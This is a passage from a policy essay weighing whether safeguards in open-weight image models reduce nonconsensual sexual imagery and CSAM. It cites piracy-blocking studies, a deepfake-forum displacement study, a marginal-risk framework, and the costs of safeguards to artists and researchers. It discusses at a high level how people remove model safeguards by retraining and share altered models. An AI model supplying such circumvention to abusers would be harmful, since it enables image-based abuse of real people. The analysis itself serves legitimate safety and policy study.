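A randomised experiment also supports this. In *Do Search Engines Influence Media Piracy?*, Sivan, Smith and Telang (2019) gave people $20, asked them to find a film online and secretly varied the search results. With ordinary results, 80% chose a legal source. When the researchers replaced the pirate links on the first page with legal ones, 94% did, although pirate links were still available on later pages. Even among people whose first search suggested they wanted a pirated copy, 15 of 17 ended up with a legal one when the results were changed, compared with 4 of 12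 when they were not.

These groups are tiny, and the experiment did not follow anyone over time. The research centre behind it receives gifts from the film industry's trade association, though Sivan and colleagues state that the association had no control over the work. Another randomised study, *Internet Piracy and Book Sales*, made pirated books harder to find, but its sample was too small to measure the effect on sales reliably.

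A barrier's effect depends heavily on how many alternatives remain. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, by Smith and co-authors, found that blocking one large pirate site in Britain in 2012 had little effect on legal viewing, because people moved to other sites or got around the block. When internet providers blocked 19 sites in 2013, former users of those sites increased their use of paid streaming by 12%. Smith later estimated the increase from the same block at 8% in *Written Testimony of Dr. Michael D. Smith* (2020), submitted to a US Senate subcommittee. A developer that adds safeguards when its competitors do not is in much the same position as the court that blocked a single site.

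Enforcement also has to continue. According to the testimony, a Swedish law raised music sales by 36% for six months, but sales then fell back because people saw that the authorities rarely enforced it. The Hudson Institute memo repeats the 36% increase but leaves out the later fall.

The analogy with film piracy fails because there is no lawful version of a sexual picture of an unwilling classmate. Someone who can't find a pirated film can buy the film legally, and the studies mostly measure how many people do so. Someone who can't make the picture must give up or find another way to get it, and sales figures can't measure how many would do each.

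Second, the studies concern links and websites. A safeguard in a model's weights is more like the copy protection on a DVD, because once one person has broken it, everyone else can download the result. The piracy evidence therefore supports action by search engines, app stores and hosting platforms, but has little bearing on concept removal or training-data filtering.

### A website closure and a new law in 2025

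More direct evidence comes from the study that found that posts on 4chan rose after MrDeepFakes closed in May 2025. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro treated the closure and the House vote on the TAKE IT DOWN Act a week earlier as a single shock. They followed 4chan and two pornography sites, which they call Website A and Website B, for 48 weeks, including 23 after the vote.

For each section with synthetic sexual images, they estimated what would have happened without the shock. If Y₁ₜ, Y₂ₜ and so on are the numbers of posts in ordinary pornography sections of the same site in week t, the estimate is

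Ŷₜ = w₁Y₁ₜ + w₂Y₂ₜ + …

The weights w are never negative and add up to 1. They were chosen so that Ŷₜ followed the real number of posts, Yₜ, as closely as possible before the shock. After the shock, the difference Yₜ − Ŷₜ is the estimated effect. The researchers then repeated the calculation for each ordinary section, as though the shock had targeted it, and ranked the results by how far each section departed from its earlier pattern.

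| Section | Average change in posts a week | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| Website B, AI-generated | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Website B, fakes | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| Website B, celebrities | −65 | 8th of 48 |

Website A also gained about 111 newly active contributors a week. The increase there began in March, before the vote, perhaps because users anticipated the law or because a British compliance deadline fell that month. The results for Website B are less relevant to NCII because an AI-generated picture may show an invented person. The two sections more likely to show real people did not change significantly.

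Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the pressure mainly moved activity to other sites, but that probably explains only part of the increase. MrDeepFakes had received 48,734 posts by late 2023, or roughly 160 a week since it opened, while Website A alone gained 737. Even if MrDeepFakes had become much busier since then, its former users would have had to post far more than before to account for the whole increase.

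Better tools are another likely cause. Models that can copy a person's appearance from a single photograph became available during the same months, and they would have increased activity in the deepfake sections but not in the ordinary pornography sections used for comparison. The closure could therefore have slowed a rise that was already under way without this method detecting the effect.

The study also ended in September 2025, before the May 2026 deadline for platforms to set up the removal process that the act requires. It is good evidence that closing one site and passing a law did not stop the activity, but it did not test steady enforcement or any safeguard in a model.

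Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro compare their results with the effects of two 2018 US laws against sex trafficking. Two large sites for sex advertisements closed, but a later study found no apparent effect on prostitution arrests or violence against women, and within months more people were visiting offshore sites. Two of that study's three authors, Smith and Brett Danaher, had also found that closing the file-sharing site Megaupload raised film studios' digital revenue by 6.5% to 8.5%. Whether people turn to a lawful product or to another site of the same kind probably explains much of the difference between the two cases.

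### A barrier that stops 90 people out of 100

How much a barrier reduces harm depends largely on what people do after it stops them. Suppose 100 people each want ten sexual images of someone they know. Without a barrier, they make 1,000 images. A safeguard stops 90 of the people, and the other ten get past it.

| What the ten people do | Images | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Make images only for themselves | 100 | 90% |
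| Each also serve three of the people who were stopped | 400 | 60% |
| Each also serve nine of the people who were stopped | 1,000 | None |

The safeguard is equally strong in all three cases. If b is the share of people it stops and r is the share of those people who get the same images some other way, then

reduction = b × (1 − r)

Let r be the share of people stopped by a safeguard who find another way to make the images, whether through a provider, a nudification service or an older model. If r is 80%, a safeguard that stops 90% of people reduces the number of images by 18%. Improving the safeguard to stop 99% raises the reduction only to 19.8%. Keeping the original safeguard and halving r to 40% raises it to 54%.

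The value of r is unknown and surely differs between groups. On the 4chan board, fewer than a quarter of requests had a visible match, which suggests that providers do not replace everything people would have made themselves. But some of the people who got no image there presumably went elsewhere. The value could also exceed 1 if providers attract people who would never have tried to make such images themselves.

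This example also shows why researchers can reach opposite conclusions about the same safeguard. The child-filtering experiment measured how long a model could resist one attacker who was willing to retrain it. By that standard, a safeguard that fails within an hour provides almost no security. Kamachee and colleagues ask whether fewer people across the population will produce abusive images, and a safeguard that fails against a determined attacker can still help reduce that number.

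How much a barrier that some people can cross reduces harm depends on the offence. With CSAM, one person who removes a model's safeguards can enable many others, because offenders share altered models. But someone who impulsively tries to make an abusive image of a former partner after an argument may give up if the first tool refuses, and even a day's delay could prevent the harm.

### The marginal risk of a new model

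Kapoor and colleagues offer a way to make the sceptic's first premise precise. They define marginal risk as the harm a model adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools:

added harm = harm with old tools and the new model − harm with old tools alone

Their method has six steps. They reviewed seven earlier studies of different kinds of misuse, and six had left out at least part of this analysis. Their own preliminary assessment of altered intimate images found "considerable marginal risk". Older tools had already done a good deal of harm, and one Telegram bot had produced over 100,000 sexualised images of women by 2020. But likeness models were much easier for non-experts to use than photo-editing software.

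That assessment compared open-weight models as a group with the tools that came before them. A model released today has to be compared with Stable Diffusion, FLUX and everything people have built on them. FLUX 3 Image Klein, which Black Forest Labs released in October 2026, is a useful example:

| Step | Applied to FLUX 3 Image Klein |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Someone with a home computer and a few photographs wants a sexual image of a person they know |
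| Existing risk | Other open-weight models already copy a person's appearance, and nudification sites have charged about 31 cents an image |
| Existing defences | App-store removals, takedown duties and criminal law |
| Evidence of marginal risk | Any gain in likeness, speed or ease over those tools, both as released and after retraining |
| Ease of defence | The developer can act before release, and platforms can refuse altered versions |
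| Uncertainty | How quickly retraining restores nudity, and how many people would switch to the new model |

The fourth step determines the result. The model accepts as many reference pictures as Qwen-Image-2.1 and is only a little smaller, so it lowers the hardware barrier only slightly. If it is also no better at copying a face, its marginal risk is probably small. A developer could check this by comparing how the two models perform the same harmless edits on photographs of consenting volunteers. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still don't make such comparisons systematically. It adds that a comparison at release is not enough, because later fine-tuning can weaken a model's protections.

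Sceptics are right that a safeguard on a new model does almost nothing about the harm that older models already make possible. It can prevent only the harm that the new model would add, which may be small.

However, judging each release against the latest tools can hide how much harm builds up over many releases. Suppose each of ten successive models increases harm by 5%. Every developer could call its own contribution small, but together the models would increase harm by 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). Kapoor and colleagues allow for other baselines, such as offering the same model only through the developer's servers. That comparison would make an open release look riskier, provided the developer enforced its rules better than xAI did with Grok.

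### What safeguards cost lawful users

When developers remove nudity from a model's weights, lawful users lose it too. Mink and colleagues cite research in which queer artists found that safety measures restricted their work and how they could represent queer identities. They also note that American officials once used obscenity rules to keep federal money from AIDS education that might "promote, or encourage, homosexual activities". Rules against sexual content have often affected minorities most, and a filter trained on conventional judgements of indecency could do the same.

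Restrictions outside the model can be just as broad. After attorneys general from most US states asked companies to act against nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII), some companies cut off services that hosted models made for abuse, while others restricted AI-generated sexual content in general. Mink and colleagues support cutting off those services but are more concerned about the general restrictions, which affect people who have done nothing wrong.

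A barrier can even attract people. Some of the creators Mink and colleagues interviewed became curious about AI-generated sexual content because a general-purpose tool had refused a request. Others wanted to challenge what they saw as censorship. The interviews can't show how common this is, but the effort of getting past a barrier evidently does not deter everyone.

Barriers also hinder researchers. Kapoor and colleagues describe a study that simulated human behaviour, including toxic speech, and needed language models without safety filters. Someone who studies how image models represent nudity in art, or who tests software for detecting NCII, may also need a model that can draw naked adults. These researchers usually have the skill to restore the capabilities they need, but an artist with no interest in programming may not.

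### The case for open weights

The benefits of openness go well beyond sexual images. Kapoor and colleagues argue that people can adapt open-weight models to languages and uses that the developers neglected. A clinic can fine-tune one without sending patients' records to another company. Scientists can examine the weights and repeat an experiment years later, even if the developer has stopped offering the model, whereas they can't rerun an experiment on a closed model that its operator has retired. Open models can also increase competition among companies that build products on them, though not among the few chip suppliers.

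Some of these benefits require access to the training data as well as the weights. Thiel was able to find links to CSAM in LAION-5B because the dataset was public, and Stable Diffusion's weights alone would not have revealed them. Outsiders can check much less when a company publishes a model but says nothing about its training data.

Most of these uses would still be possible if the model couldn't draw nudity. But safeguards conflict directly with one benefit of openness, which is that users, and not just the developer, can decide what a model should be allowed to do. Removing an ability from the weights takes some of that choice away, at least from users who can't retrain the model. That loss is easy to accept for realistic sexual images of identifiable people made without their consent, but harder to accept for erotic art, which no current safeguard in the weights can reliably separate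 from abuse.

Kamachee and colleagues accept much of this case. They think powerful open-weight models are probably inevitable and do not want to prohibit them. They suggest staged release as one compromise, in which a developer first offers the model through its own servers, watches how people misuse it and fixes what it can before publishing the weights. None of the ten video-model developers they studied reported doing this. Staged release would delay the benefits of openness instead of removing them. But running a public service costs money, and Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that this would be harder for small developers and academics than for large companies.
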